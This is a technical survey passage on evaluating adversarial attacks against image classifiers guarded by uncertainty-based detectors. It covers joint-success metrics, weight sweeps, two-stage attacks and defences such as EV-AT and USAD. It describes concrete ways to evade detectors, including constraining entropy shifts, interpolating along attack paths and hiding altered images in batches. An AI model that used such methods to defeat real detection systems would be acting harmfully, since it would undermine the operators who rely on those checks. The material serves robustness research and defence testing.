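Joint success is the share of attacked images that get a wrong label and also pass a detector whose threshold is set to flag a fixed share of clean images. *TriScore* (Gursoy and Mansard, 2026) calls this measure JOINT@5 when the detector flags 5% of clean images. JOINT@5 is similar to SR@5, but any wrong label counts.

Accuracy and detection rate are not enough to work out joint success. Here are two attacks on the same 100 images.

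| Attack | Wrong, accepted | Wrong, flagged | Right, accepted | Right, flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| B | 20 | 40 | 40 | 0 |

Attacks A and B both leave the classifier's accuracy at 40%, and the detector flags 40 of the 100 images in each case. But joint success, the share of images that are both mislabeled by the classifier and accepted by the detector, is 60% for A and only 20% for B. In general, if the classifier mislabels a share w of the images and the detector accepts a share a, joint success can range from max(0, w + a − 1) to min(w, a).

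A detector's AUC is also a poor guide to how many attacks get through. Vashagh and Razavi-Far's detector had a better-than-chance AUC of 0.645 against the Carlini and Wagner attack on CIFAR-10, but it caught only 2.7% of the adversarial images at a false positive rate of 5%. For example, a detector could rate every adversarial image as more suspicious than 65% of the clean images and less suspicious than the rest. Its AUC would be 0.65, but a threshold that flagged the most suspicious 5% of clean images would catch no attacks.

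The opposite mistake is to take a very low AUC as a sign that the attack succeeded. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, studied a detector that makes six mild changes to an image, such as blurring it or rotating it by two degrees, and checks whether the prediction stays the same. They ran a weighted-sum attack for 20 steps on four CIFAR-10 networks.

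| λ | Labels changed, ε = 4/255 | AUC, ε = 4/255 | Labels changed, ε = 8/255 | AUC, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 0.81 | 100% | 0.76 |
| 1 | 70% | 0.67 | 86% | 0.67 |
| 5 | 6% | 0.09 | 9% | 0.05 |

The attack with λ = 5 changed so few labels that its joint success is at most 6% at the smaller budget and 9% at the larger one, although it is by far the strongest attack by AUC alone. Most of the attacked images kept their labels, and their predictions became more stable than those for clean images.

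The attack's objective helps to explain why. It maximises

L(x′, y) − λ · (average over T of [ L(T(x′), ŷ(x′)) + |c(T(x′)) − c(x′)| ]),

where T stands for each of the six changes, ŷ(x′) is the label that the network currently gives the image, and c is the probability of the top class. While the label is still right, ŷ(x′) is the true class, so the λ term rewards the attack for making the true class more probable in the six changed copies. With λ = 5, this outweighs the first term. Once the label is wrong, both terms favour the wrong class. A two-stage attack could leave out the λ term until then, but Kalita and Singh did not test stronger objectives.

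### A full sweep of the weight

Gursoy and Mansard's detector, TriScore, works with an already trained image classifier. It combines three measures: the overall size of the logits, how close the prediction is to changing, and how much the prediction shifts when the image is flipped or cropped. The attack raised the classification loss and lowered the TriScore, with λ as the weight on the detector. It ran for 40 steps without restarts, with an L-infinity budget of 4/255, on 2,000 ImageNet photographs for each of four networks. Gursoy and Mansard reported joint success for six values of λ.

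The table gives JOINT@5 in percent. The last column is the share of photographs each network mislabelled before the attack, calculated from the number it labelled correctly.

| Network | λ = 0 | λ = 0.25 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 | λ = 4 | Mislabelled before the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 77.0 | 96.0 | 95.3 | 70.7 | 26.2 | 24.2 | 24.4 |
| RegNet | 44.7 | 97.2 | 97.1 | 87.4 | 17.6 | 14.8 | 14.7 |
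| ViT-B/16 | 33.2 | 82.4 | 86.5 | 80.6 | 24.7 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| Swin-T | 16.3 | 98.9 | 99.3 | 97.4 | 31.0 | 21.6 | 19.0 |

On Swin-T, joint success rose from 16.3% at λ = 0 to 99.3% at λ = 0.5, then fell to 31.0% at λ = 2. A tester who tried only 0 and 2 might have concluded that TriScore withstands most attacks on that network. On the other three networks, joint success was lower at λ = 2 than at λ = 0, where the attack ignores the detector.

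The lowest figures overstate what the attack achieved, because they include photographs that the network would have mislabelled without it. At λ = 4, joint success is within 0.3 percentage points of the original error rate on three of the networks. The attack probably changed almost no labels on those networks and only helped existing errors pass the detector. Swin-T's 16.3% at λ = 0 does not show that the attack worked either, because with a threshold that flags 5% of clean images, roughly 14% to 19% of the photographs would have been both wrong and accepted without any attack.

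Counting only the photographs that the network originally labelled correctly avoids this problem. Gursoy and Mansard counted this way, using the best λ for each network, and found joint success rates between 85.1% and 99.4%, so the rates are still high under this stricter count.

Gursoy and Mansard scaled each gradient to length 1 before adding them, which may have helped the attack. Given the cosines that Yun's group measured for a different detector, a small step along the scaled sum improves both objectives if λ is between 0.03 and 32 on clean images and between 0.76 and 1.31 on mislabelled ones. A fixed λ such as 1 therefore works in both cases, whereas no fixed λ did without scaling. Scaling requires a separate backward pass for each objective.

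TriScore's best values of λ were lower, at 0.25 and 0.5, perhaps because its cosines differ from those of Yun's detector.

A two-stage attack has to beat the tuned weighted sum to count as stronger. On Swin-T, the weighted sum already reached 98.9% with λ = 0.25, so a two-stage attack that reached 99% would be only marginally better, despite a large gain over λ = 2. Gursoy and Mansard did not run a two-stage attack. ViT-B/16 would be the most informative network to try it on, because the best weighted sum still failed on 13.5% of the photographs. Nearly all of these failures came from the detector, since the attack caused errors on 99.7% of the photographs that the network had first labelled correctly.

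### Several attacks on the same input

A defender has to worry about every input that any available attack can get through. Suppose that a weighted-sum attack succeeds on 70% of the images, a two-stage attack succeeds on 60%, and both succeed on 45%. The share on which at least one succeeds is

70% + 60% − 45% = 85%.

This per-input worst case could have been as low as 70%, if the two-stage attack had succeeded only on inputs where the weighted-sum attack also did, or as high as 100%. Although the two-stage attack is weaker in this example, leaving it out would overstate the system's robustness by 15 points.

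An attack succeeds only if the classifier mislabels an altered image and the detector accepts that same image. If one attack produces a wrong label that the detector flags and another produces a right label that it accepts, neither has succeeded. With a Bayesian neural network, the tester should also recheck each apparent success with fresh weight samples. Otherwise, running more attacks gives the attacker more chances to succeed only because of which weights were sampled.

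A two-stage attack takes twice as much compute as a single attack, so the fair comparison is with two runs of the single attack. If a second run of the weighted-sum attack from new random starting points would have raised its success rate from 70% to 80%, a two-stage attack that reaches 85% adds 5 points.

The overlap also helps show whether a difference between two attacks could be due to chance. Only the weighted sum succeeds on 25% of the images, and only the two-stage attack succeeds on 15%. In a test on 100 images, the weighted sum therefore leads by 10. The standard error of that difference is about the square root of 25 + 15, or 6.3, so the lead is weak evidence. With 1,000 images, the lead is 100 and the standard error is 20, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

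### Detectors that also reject very low uncertainty

Joint success depends on what the detector rejects, and a detector can reject low uncertainty as well as high. Schweighofer and colleagues used PGD with an L-infinity budget of 8/255 to attack one network from an ensemble of ten, and kept only the images whose predicted label changed from right to wrong. The attacked network's entropy was lower on these images than on the originals, so they treated low uncertainty, rather than high, as the sign of an attack. With this rule, the single network's entropy separated adversarial images from clean ones better than any other measure they tried.

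Kalita and Singh's figures suggest how well such a rule could work against an attacker who doesn't expect it. They ran ten steps of PGD on 14 CIFAR-10 networks and used low softmax confidence as the sign of an attack. The AUC was 0.370 at a budget of 2/255, 0.105 at 4/255 and 0.023 at 8/255. Using high confidence as the sign instead would give 0.630, 0.895 and 0.977.

The reversed rule fails against attacks that raise uncertainty, as FGSM did in the same tests by Schweighofer's group. A two-sided detector covers both cases by accepting an image only if

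ℓ ≤ u(x) ≤ τ,

where ℓ is a lower threshold on the uncertainty estimate u and τ is the usual upper one. The lower threshold uses up part of the permitted false alarms. If the defender can afford to flag 50 of 1,000 clean images, a one-sided detector flags the 50 most uncertain. A two-sided detector that divides them equally flags the 25 most uncertain and the 25 least uncertain, so its upper threshold is looser.

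Schweighofer's group warned that attackers could make their detector useless by limiting how far the entropy moves from its clean value. In a two-stage attack, the second stage would then minimise

( u(x′) − u(x) )²

instead of u(x′). The attack by Malinin and Gales that swaps two class probabilities works on the same principle. PGD+ has no lower limit on uncertainty, so a two-sided detector could catch some of the images that a one-sided one accepts. The attacker could avoid this by stopping the second stage once the uncertainty falls below τ.

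Even plain PGD can produce suitable images when the detector uses entropy. If two classes tie for first place, neither has a probability above 0.5, so the entropy is at least log 2, or 0.69. Suppose that τ is 0.5 and that PGD ends with a wrong label and an entropy below ℓ. The path from the clean image has a last point at which the true class ties for first place. After that point the label is always wrong, and the entropy falls from at least 0.69 to below ℓ, so it must pass through the accepted range.

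The attacker can find such a point by searching the straight lines between successive images of the run, which stay within the perturbation budget. The argument assumes a network with fixed weights, or a fixed set of weight samples, and a detector that uses only the entropy of the prediction that determines the label. An ensemble can give a defender more to check. When Schweighofer's group attacked the single network, the entropy of that network's prediction fell, but the entropy of the ensemble's averaged prediction rose slightly.

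### Signs that a search has failed

Low joint success can mean that the system is robust or that the attack's search was poor. A tester can tell which by checking the gradients, increasing the budget and trying attacks that use other search methods.

As Feng's group advised, the gradient should not shrink to zero while the attack is still trying to change the label. In the second stage, however, the attacker wants the classifier to be almost certain of a wrong label, and the gradient of the entropy shrinks as the prediction nears certainty. The tester should therefore record the label and the uncertainty along with the size of the gradient.

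A large enough budget should break any classifier. With pixel values from 0 to 1 and an L-infinity budget of 0.5, the attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey. A classifier with ten equally common classes can then be right at most 10% of the time. The detector might still reject the grey image, so testing for joint success, where the attack fools both the classifier and the detector, needs a larger budget. At a budget of 1, the attacker can replace any image with an ordinary picture of another class that the detector accepts. Joint success should therefore approach 100% as the budget grows. If it levels off early or falls, the search is probably missing successful images.

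For a network with random weights, the tester can attack a deterministic copy and try the resulting images on the original. The copy can be the same network with its weight samples fixed or its dropout turned off, as in the first stage of TransferPGD+. Yuan and colleagues instead trained an ordinary network to imitate the averaged predictions of a BNN. If the transferred images succeed more often than a direct attack, the direct attack has missed some of the network's errors.

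In tests on MNIST with a budget of 0.1, networks trained with HMC kept about 95% accuracy under PGD, but images from the imitation network fooled them considerably more often. ZOO, which estimates the gradient from changes in the output, did about as well as PGD, so comparing the two didn't show that PGD had missed anything.

The most effective attack on these networks was a genetic algorithm, which uses no gradients at all:

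1. Draw many random changes within the budget and add each one to the original image.
2. Score the resulting images by their classification loss.
3. Pick pairs at random and keep the higher-scoring image of each pair.
4. Combine the winners and randomly alter some of the results.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a fixed number of rounds and return the image with the highest score.

On some of the HMC networks, the attack found adversarial examples for up to 40% of the MNIST images that the gradient attacks had failed to change. On FashionMNIST, with a budget of 0.05, it also did best against the HMC networks, but PGD was stronger against most of the others.

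Yuan and colleagues thought the results confirmed that gradients mislead attackers of accurate BNNs. Feng's group later traced similar findings, by a team that overlapped with Yuan's, to coding errors. Under either explanation, accuracy under PGD did not measure the networks' true robustness. An attacker could test joint success in the same way by changing the scoring in step 2 to rank all wrong labels above right ones, and to rank the wrong labels from lowest to highest uncertainty.

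In 2020, Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein released AutoAttack, a widely used set of four attacks on a classifier's predicted label. It includes versions of PGD that adjust their step size automatically and an attack that uses random search instead of gradients. AutoAttack reports the worst case for each image, counting it as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds. Because it needs little tuning, it is a useful check on the first stage of a two-stage attack.

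AutoAttack is a poor check on the second stage because it ignores the detector. Gursoy and Mansard tested the TriScore detector on Swin-T with three attacks that did not target it. AutoAttack was the most thorough of the three at changing labels, but its images were the easiest to detect, with an AUC of 0.70, compared with 0.63 for PGD and 0.58 for the Carlini and Wagner attack.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far added the missing stage by taking images from AutoAttack and running 80 steps of PGD that took the detector into account. On CIFAR-10, the detector accepted 57.1% of the successful images, compared with 57.2% when PGD targeted the classifier and detector together from the start, and 57.5% when a version of PGD with an adjustable step size did the same. The results on SVHN and STL-10 were just as close. Starting from an already misclassified image brought no clear advantage against this detector,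 and AutoAttack added computing time.

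## 2024 to 2026, defences tested against attacks on label and uncertainty

A defence can stop a two-stage attack at the first stage, by keeping the label correct, or at the second, by keeping errors uncertain enough for the system to reject them. A convincing test therefore needs an attacker who tries to get a wrong label accepted. Many defences published since 2024 were tested against attackers with an easier or different goal.

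### A second stage that raises entropy

Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, tested defences for Bayesian neural networks with an attack they call PGD+. Like the attack by Feng's group, it starts with PGD against the label, but its second stage raises entropy, whereas Feng's lowers it. Each stage of PGD+ takes 25 steps.

On MNIST, with an L2 budget of 2, an undefended network kept 53% accuracy under this attack but only 6% under 50 steps of plain PGD. The second stage, which raises entropy, probably undid much of the first. A single PGD step cut accuracy to 32%, so the 25 steps of the first stage should have cut it further, before it recovered to 53% in the second.

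An entropy-raising step takes probability away from the leading class, as the entropy gradient shows. After a successful first stage, the leading class is a wrong one, so the step moves the image back towards the decision boundary. For example, if the first stage ends at (0.02, 0.97, 0.01), with the true class listed first, the second stage might reach (0.45, 0.50, 0.05), where the label is still wrong, or (0.50, 0.45, 0.05), where it is right again. Both have an entropy of 0.86, so the objective does not favour the outcome that keeps the label wrong.

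The network's average classification loss is consistent with this explanation. It was 16.3 under PGD and 3.0 under Arce's PGD+, so the second stage had also made the remaining errors much less confident. A detector that rejects inputs with high uncertainty would catch such errors more easily.

In regression, where the model predicts a number, Arce's PGD+ was a stronger attack than PGD. On a dataset of wine quality scores, the undefended network's root-mean-square error rose from 0.75 to 15.2 under PGD and to 22.5 under PGD+. A regression model has no decision boundary for the second stage to cross. Moving an input away from the training data can increase both the error and the spread of the predictions, so the two objectives need not conflict.

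### Training against a distribution of attacks

Arce and colleagues represent the attacker by a probability distribution p(x′ | x, ω) over altered images x′, given the original image x and the network's weights ω. Their main defence trains the network on images drawn from this distribution. It maximises

E_q[ Σ E[ log p(y | x′, ω) ] ] − KL( q ‖ prior ),

where the sum runs over the training images and the inner average is over altered versions of each one. This is the usual objective of variational inference with altered images in place of clean ones.

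The researchers tried several distributions. OS50 uses a one-step attack with added Gaussian noise for half of its training images and clean images for the rest. MIX uses Gaussian noise and one-step attacks with three objectives, one of which is entropy. NN50 trains a second network to generate the changes and also uses clean images for half of each batch.

A different defence leaves training alone and tries to work out which image the attacker started from. It predicts

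p(y | x′) ≈ (1/S) Σₛ Σᵢ wₛᵢ p(y | xᵢ, ωₛ),

where the xᵢ are training images and the ωₛ are S weight samples. The weight wₛᵢ is large if an attack on xᵢ would be likely to produce x′. The system thus labels possible originals and never labels x′ itself. An online version also gives more influence to weight samples that make x′ more likely.

The table gives accuracy on MNIST, in percent, with the same budget of 2.

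| Defence | Clean | PGD, 50 steps | Arce's PGD+ | Raising entropy only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96 | 6 | 53 | 89 |
| One-step adversarial training | 87 | 14 | 60 | 79 |
| OS50 | 96 | 67 | 84 | 93 |
| MIX | 97 | 70 | 87 | 94 |
| NN50 | 96 | 60 | 83 | 93 |
| Inferring the original | 87 | 77 | 85 | 86 |
| Inferring the original, online | 89 | 81 | 84 | 88 |

Plain PGD did more damage than PGD+ in every row, so the PGD column better shows how well these defences protect the label. Inferring the original image did best against PGD, but it lost accuracy on clean images. Its online version took about 2.5 seconds per MNIST image, compared with 1.6 milliseconds for the ordinary network.

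The version without online weighting also made extremely confident errors, which an uncertainty threshold would do little to catch. Its average loss on clean images was 10.2, although it mislabelled only 13% of them. With ten classes, a correctly labelled image has a loss of at most 2.3, so the mislabelled images must have had an average loss of at least 60.

The adversarial training baseline used a one-step attack, so it is weaker than the multi-step PGD training used by Mądry's group. The large gap between this baseline and OS50 is evidence that adding noise helps one-step training, but it doesn't show how OS50 would compare with multi-step PGD training.

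Arce's group also tested selective prediction on equal numbers of MNIST digits and FashionMNIST clothes. The attacker used Arce's PGD+ to mislabel the digits and raise their entropy, and also lowered the entropy of the clothes. The system then rejected the more uncertain half of all the images. MIX and NN50 had the highest accuracy on the accepted images at every attack strength.

Raising the entropy of the digits makes sense in this test, because the attacker wants the system to reject them and accept the clothes. The results don't show whether MIX or NN50 would catch a mislabelled digit whose entropy the attacker had lowered. Feng's version of PGD+ would test that.

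### Does adversarial training protect uncertainty?

Adversarial training normally aims to protect the predicted label. Ledda and colleagues asked whether it also limits how far an attacker can move the uncertainty estimate, and started with a theoretical argument for the two-class case.

Suppose that a share z of the training examples at some point x belong to class A. Ordinary training has its lowest loss when the network gives A a probability of α = z. Now let an attacker lower the probability of the correct class by β, whichever class that is. The expected loss becomes

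−z log(α − β) − (1 − z) log(1 − α − β).

Setting its derivative to zero gives α = z − β(2z − 1), which can also be written as

α − 0.5 = (1 − 2β)(z − 0.5).

When β is below 0.5, adversarial training moves the ideal prediction towards 0.5 without crossing it. With z = 0.9 and β = 0.2, for example, α falls from 0.9 to 0.74 and the entropy rises from 0.33 to 0.57.

Ledda's group concluded that adversarial training should protect against both attacks that raise entropy and attacks that lower it. An attack that raises entropy to its two-class maximum has to move the image to the decision boundary, which adversarial training makes harder. An attack that lowers entropy has to reduce it by more, because entropy starts higher in an adversarially trained model.

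The protection described in the second argument is weaker than it seems, because a defender usually sets the detector's threshold from the uncertainties of clean images. If training raises those uncertainties, the threshold rises too, and the attacker no longer has to push entropy as low. The theory also assumes unlimited data, two classes and a training process that has reached equilibrium.

Ledda and colleagues defined an image's uncertainty span as the highest entropy an attacker can reach within the budget minus the lowest. They estimated it with 150 PGD steps to raise entropy and 150 to lower it, for 23 adversarially trained networks from RobustBench, a public collection of robust models. The L-infinity budget was 8/255 for the 15 CIFAR-10 networks and 4/255 for the eight ImageNet networks.

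On CIFAR-10, the average span was between 0.34 and 0.92 for 14 of the 15 networks, out of a possible 2.30. The other network averaged 0.15, which the group considered unreliable because that network's design can hide its gradients from an attacker. On ImageNet, the averages ranged from 1.35 to 2.27, out of a possible 6.91.

Robust accuracy predicted the span poorly. A CIFAR-10 network with a robust accuracy of 52.5% had an average span of 0.34, while one with 63.9% had the widest span, 0.92. The most robust network, at 71.1%, had a span of 0.37.

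These 23 networks included no ordinary one for comparison, so the results don't measure how much adversarial training narrowed the span. Ledda and colleagues' journal version, published online in October 2025, adds such a comparison on semantic segmentation. The average span was 2.64 for an ordinary network and 0.25 for an adversarially trained one, out of a possible 3.04. The two networks also had different architectures, which may account for part of the gap. The journal version also corrects a formula in the 2024 preprint that had swapped the attack that raises uncertainty with the one that lowers it.

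The attacks in the study targeted only uncertainty, which is all an attacker needs to change when an image comes from an unfamiliar class. Ledda and colleagues lowered the entropy of six of the CIFAR-10 networks' predictions on CIFAR-100 images from classes the networks had not learned. With a budget of 8/255, the detection AUC fell from between 0.82 and 0.84 to between 0.64 and 0.68 for five of the networks, and from 0.84 to 0.35 for the sixth, which had the widest span. Ordinary networks had done worse in the group's earlier tests.

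For images from familiar classes, adversarial training limits joint success mainly by making the label harder to change. Joint success requires a wrong label, so its rate can't exceed 100% minus the robust accuracy. For the most robust network, with a measured robust accuracy of 71.1%, this limit is about 29%, provided that the attack used in the measurement found every image that can be mislabelled.

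Once the label is wrong, getting past the detector may take little extra work. On that network and three similar ones, the entropy of clean images was spread almost evenly between 0.6 and 1.8, so a threshold that flags the most uncertain 5% would be at about 1.74. A prediction that assigns 53% probability to a wrong class and divides the rest equally among the other nine has an entropy of 1.72, so the system would accept it.

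### Evidential adversarial training

Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026), in *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, built uncertainty into the training objective. Their method, evidential adversarial training (EV-AT), uses a network that returns the parameters α of a Dirichlet distribution, as a Prior Network does. Training minimises

L(α, y) + β · D( log α, log α′ ),

where L rewards correct and suitably certain predictions on the clean image, α′ is the output for an attacked version of it, and D measures the difference between the two outputs. During training, PGD looks for the altered image that makes D as large as possible.

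The logarithms matter because the softmax of log α equals the predicted probabilities. If an attack changes no entry of log α by more than ρ, the ratio between any two class probabilities changes by a factor of at most e^(2ρ), so a label three times as probable as its nearest rival survives any attack with ρ below about 0.55. Training reduces the changes that PGD finds, but it does not guarantee any particular ρ for a new image.

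The main tests used AutoAttack and PGD, which target only the label. Sournac's group scored each network by the share of all inputs that were both misclassified and accepted, averaged over every acceptance rate. A network with error rate r can score no lower than r²/2, which it reaches when it is more uncertain about every error than about any correct answer. Rejecting inputs at random gives r/2.

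The next table compares these limits with the scores measured on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, using a budget of 8/255 and basic data augmentation. All figures are percentages. TRADES-AWP and IKL-AT are established variants of adversarial training that penalise differences between clean and attacked predictions.

| Training method | Accuracy | Measured score | Perfect ranking | Random rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
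| Adversarial training | 51.6 | 12.3 | 11.7 | 24.2 |
| TRADES-AWP | 55.9 | 11.3 | 9.7 | 22.1 |
| IKL-AT | 56.2 | 11.3 | 9.6 | 21.9 |
| EV-AT | 55.4 | 10.7 | 10.0 | 22.3 |

EV-AT had the best score, but it beat ordinary adversarial training because it was more accurate. Both were within a percentage point of a perfect ranking of their errors. EV-AT ranked its errors better than TRADES-AWP and IKL-AT, which were slightly more accurate.

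All four networks ranked their errors far better than chance, so AutoAttack did little to hide them. This fits Gursoy and Mansard's finding that AutoAttack's images were the easiest of three kinds to detect. AutoAttack's standard implementation may also have helped the networks, because it returns the original image when no attack succeeds. The correctly labelled images in such a test are therefore clean.

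Sournac's group also removed parts of the method one at a time and averaged the results over clean and attacked images. The full method had an accuracy of 71.5% and a score of 6.7. Without adversarial weight perturbation, an existing technique that trains a network to withstand small harmful changes to its weights, it had an accuracy of 68.5% and a score of 8.2. Ordinary adversarial training with the same data augmentation had similar results, at 67.8% and 7.9.

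Aiming the training attack at the Dirichlet parameters did not improve the ranking either. When the group replaced it with an ordinary attack on the classification loss, the score improved from 6.7 to 6.4 and accuracy barely changed. These results make EV-AT promising for training classifiers, but its uncertainty estimate still needs testing against an attacker who tries to lower that estimate on mislabelled images.

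### Detectors trained on attacks that target both

Lapid and colleagues trained their defence on attacks that target the label and the detector together. The defence leaves the classifier unchanged and retrains only the detector, a separate network that sorts images into clean and adversarial. For each batch of clean images, the method runs Orthogonal PGD against the classifier and the detector, adds the resulting adversarial images to the batch and trains the detector to recognise them. The classifier therefore gives clean images the same labels as before, although the detector can still reject some of them.

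Selective and Orthogonal PGD had average success rates of 2% or less against the retrained detectors. These detectors also detected attacks on classifiers not used in their training, mostly with an AUC of 0.99 or more. In contrast, Vashagh and Razavi-Far's verifier accepted more than half of the successful adversarial images when PGD targeted it and the classifier together.

Before the detector was retrained, the attacker's loss on it fell to zero within a few steps. After retraining, the loss levelled off early at a much higher value, which Lapid's group took as evidence that the detector was robust. However, a stalled search could also explain the plateau. The attacks were already known to miss adversarial images, since they sometimes succeeded more often at a smaller budget than at a larger one.

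### What a robust detector would imply

Florian Tramèr gave a general reason to be cautious about such results in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2022). He proved that a detector robust within distance ε can be used to build a classifier that never abstains and is equally robust within ε/2.

Call an image x safe if the system accepts it with the right label and every image within ε of it either gets the right label or is rejected. The new classifier labels an input x′ as follows:

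1. If the original system accepts x′, return its label.
2. Otherwise, search all images within ε/2 of x′ for one that the system accepts, and return the label of that image.
3. If there is no such image, return any label.

Suppose an attacker moves a safe image x by at most ε/2 to get x′. The search always finds an image the system accepts, because x itself is accepted and lies within ε/2 of x′. The search may find a different image first, but that image is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x. Since x is safe and the system accepts this image, the system's label for it must be right. The new classifier is therefore correct on every safe image, even after an attacker changes the image by up to ε/2.

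Conversely, a classifier that is robust within ε/2 can be used to build a detector that accepts an input only if every image within ε/2 of it gets the same label. The midpoint between a safe original and an image at distance ε lies within ε/2 of both, and the classifier labels that midpoint correctly. The detector therefore either accepts the image with the right label or rejects it.

Both constructions are far too slow to use. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and moving each by up to 8 brightness levels gives 17 choices per value, or about 10³⁷⁸⁰ images to search. Gradient descent would be faster, but it could miss the accepted image that the proof relies on.

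The theorem can still be used to check a claimed result. In Lapid and colleagues' experiments, a ResNet-50 classifier mislabelled 6.6% of clean CIFAR-10 images and the detector flagged 5% of clean images. Both attacks had success rates that rounded to 0% at a budget of 16/255. If those attacks had found every adversarial image, at most about 12% of images would be unsafe, and Tramèr's construction would give a classifier with a robust accuracy of at least 88% at 8/255. The best of the networks that Ledda's group tested had a robust accuracy of 71.1% at that budget.

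Tramèr found that most of the published detectors he examined implied similarly large improvements over the best known classifiers. The attacks in those studies were probably too weak, since so many detectors are unlikely to have solved a problem on which classifier research had advanced slowly. The theorem does not rule out strong detectors, however. A very robust classifier may exist but take too long to run, while a practical detector might be possible at twice the radius. A detector with such a strong result therefore needs especially thorough tests, including attacks that don't rely on its gradients.

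The reduction applies to any system that accepts or rejects one input at a time, so it covers thresholds on entropy and mutual information as well as separate detector networks.

### Testing a batch of inputs

Tramèr's proof does not cover detectors that examine many inputs together. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a batch of incoming images comes from the same distribution as a reference set of clean ones. The test uses two measures of uncertainty, both computed from the activations near the end of the classifier.

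The first, variance discrepancy, compares how widely the two sets of images are spread. When a Gaussian kernel measures similarity, the spread of a set is 1 minus the average similarity between two different images in it. If the average similarity is 0.8 for the clean set and 0.5 for the incoming batch, the spreads are 0.2 and 0.5, and the variance discrepancy is the square of their difference, 0.09.

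The second measure adds random noise to each image several times, records how the activations vary together, and compares these patterns between the two sets. USAD combines both measures and accounts for the correlation between them. To set the threshold, it repeatedly shuffles the clean and incoming images into new groups and recalculates the combined value. It raises an alarm if the real value is higher than 95% of the shuffled ones, which limits false alarms to 5% of clean batches.

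Zhou and colleagues tested USAD with a weighted-sum attack that targeted the label and the detector together, raising the classification loss while lowering the uncertainty measure used for detection. USAD's measures differ from the entropy that Feng's group attacked. The table gives the share of fully adversarial batches that each measure detected on CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 4/255.

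| Measure | Attack | 10 images | 20 images | 50 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance discrepancy | PGD | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Variance discrepancy | Adaptive | 18.6% | 32.6% | 61.4% |
| Response to noise | PGD | 48.6% | 82.8% | 100% |
| Response to noise | Adaptive | 38.8% | 71.4% | 91.4% |
| USAD | PGD | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| USAD | Adaptive | 81.8% | 99.8% | 100% |

Variance discrepancy appeared to work perfectly until the attack targeted it. The response to noise was a less sensitive measure but harder to suppress, and combining the two worked better against the adaptive attacks than using either alone. Larger batches also helped because they let the test detect smaller differences.

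The detection rates depend on how well the weighted sum balanced the attack's two aims, as they did in the sweep of λ for TriScore. They also don't show how many images in each batch were still misclassified. A two-stage version could first make the classifier mislabel the images and then lower the USAD value of the whole batch, attacking the classifier again for any image that returned to its correct label.

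An attacker can also evade a batch test by including fewer adversarial images in each batch. With ordinary PGD and batches of 50, USAD detected 90% of batches containing 20 adversarial images, but only 35% of batches containing 10. Variance discrepancy alone detected 78% of the batches containing 10. An attacker who needs only one misclassified image to be accepted could hide it among 49 ordinary images, and even a correct alarm would not identify which of the 50 had been altered.
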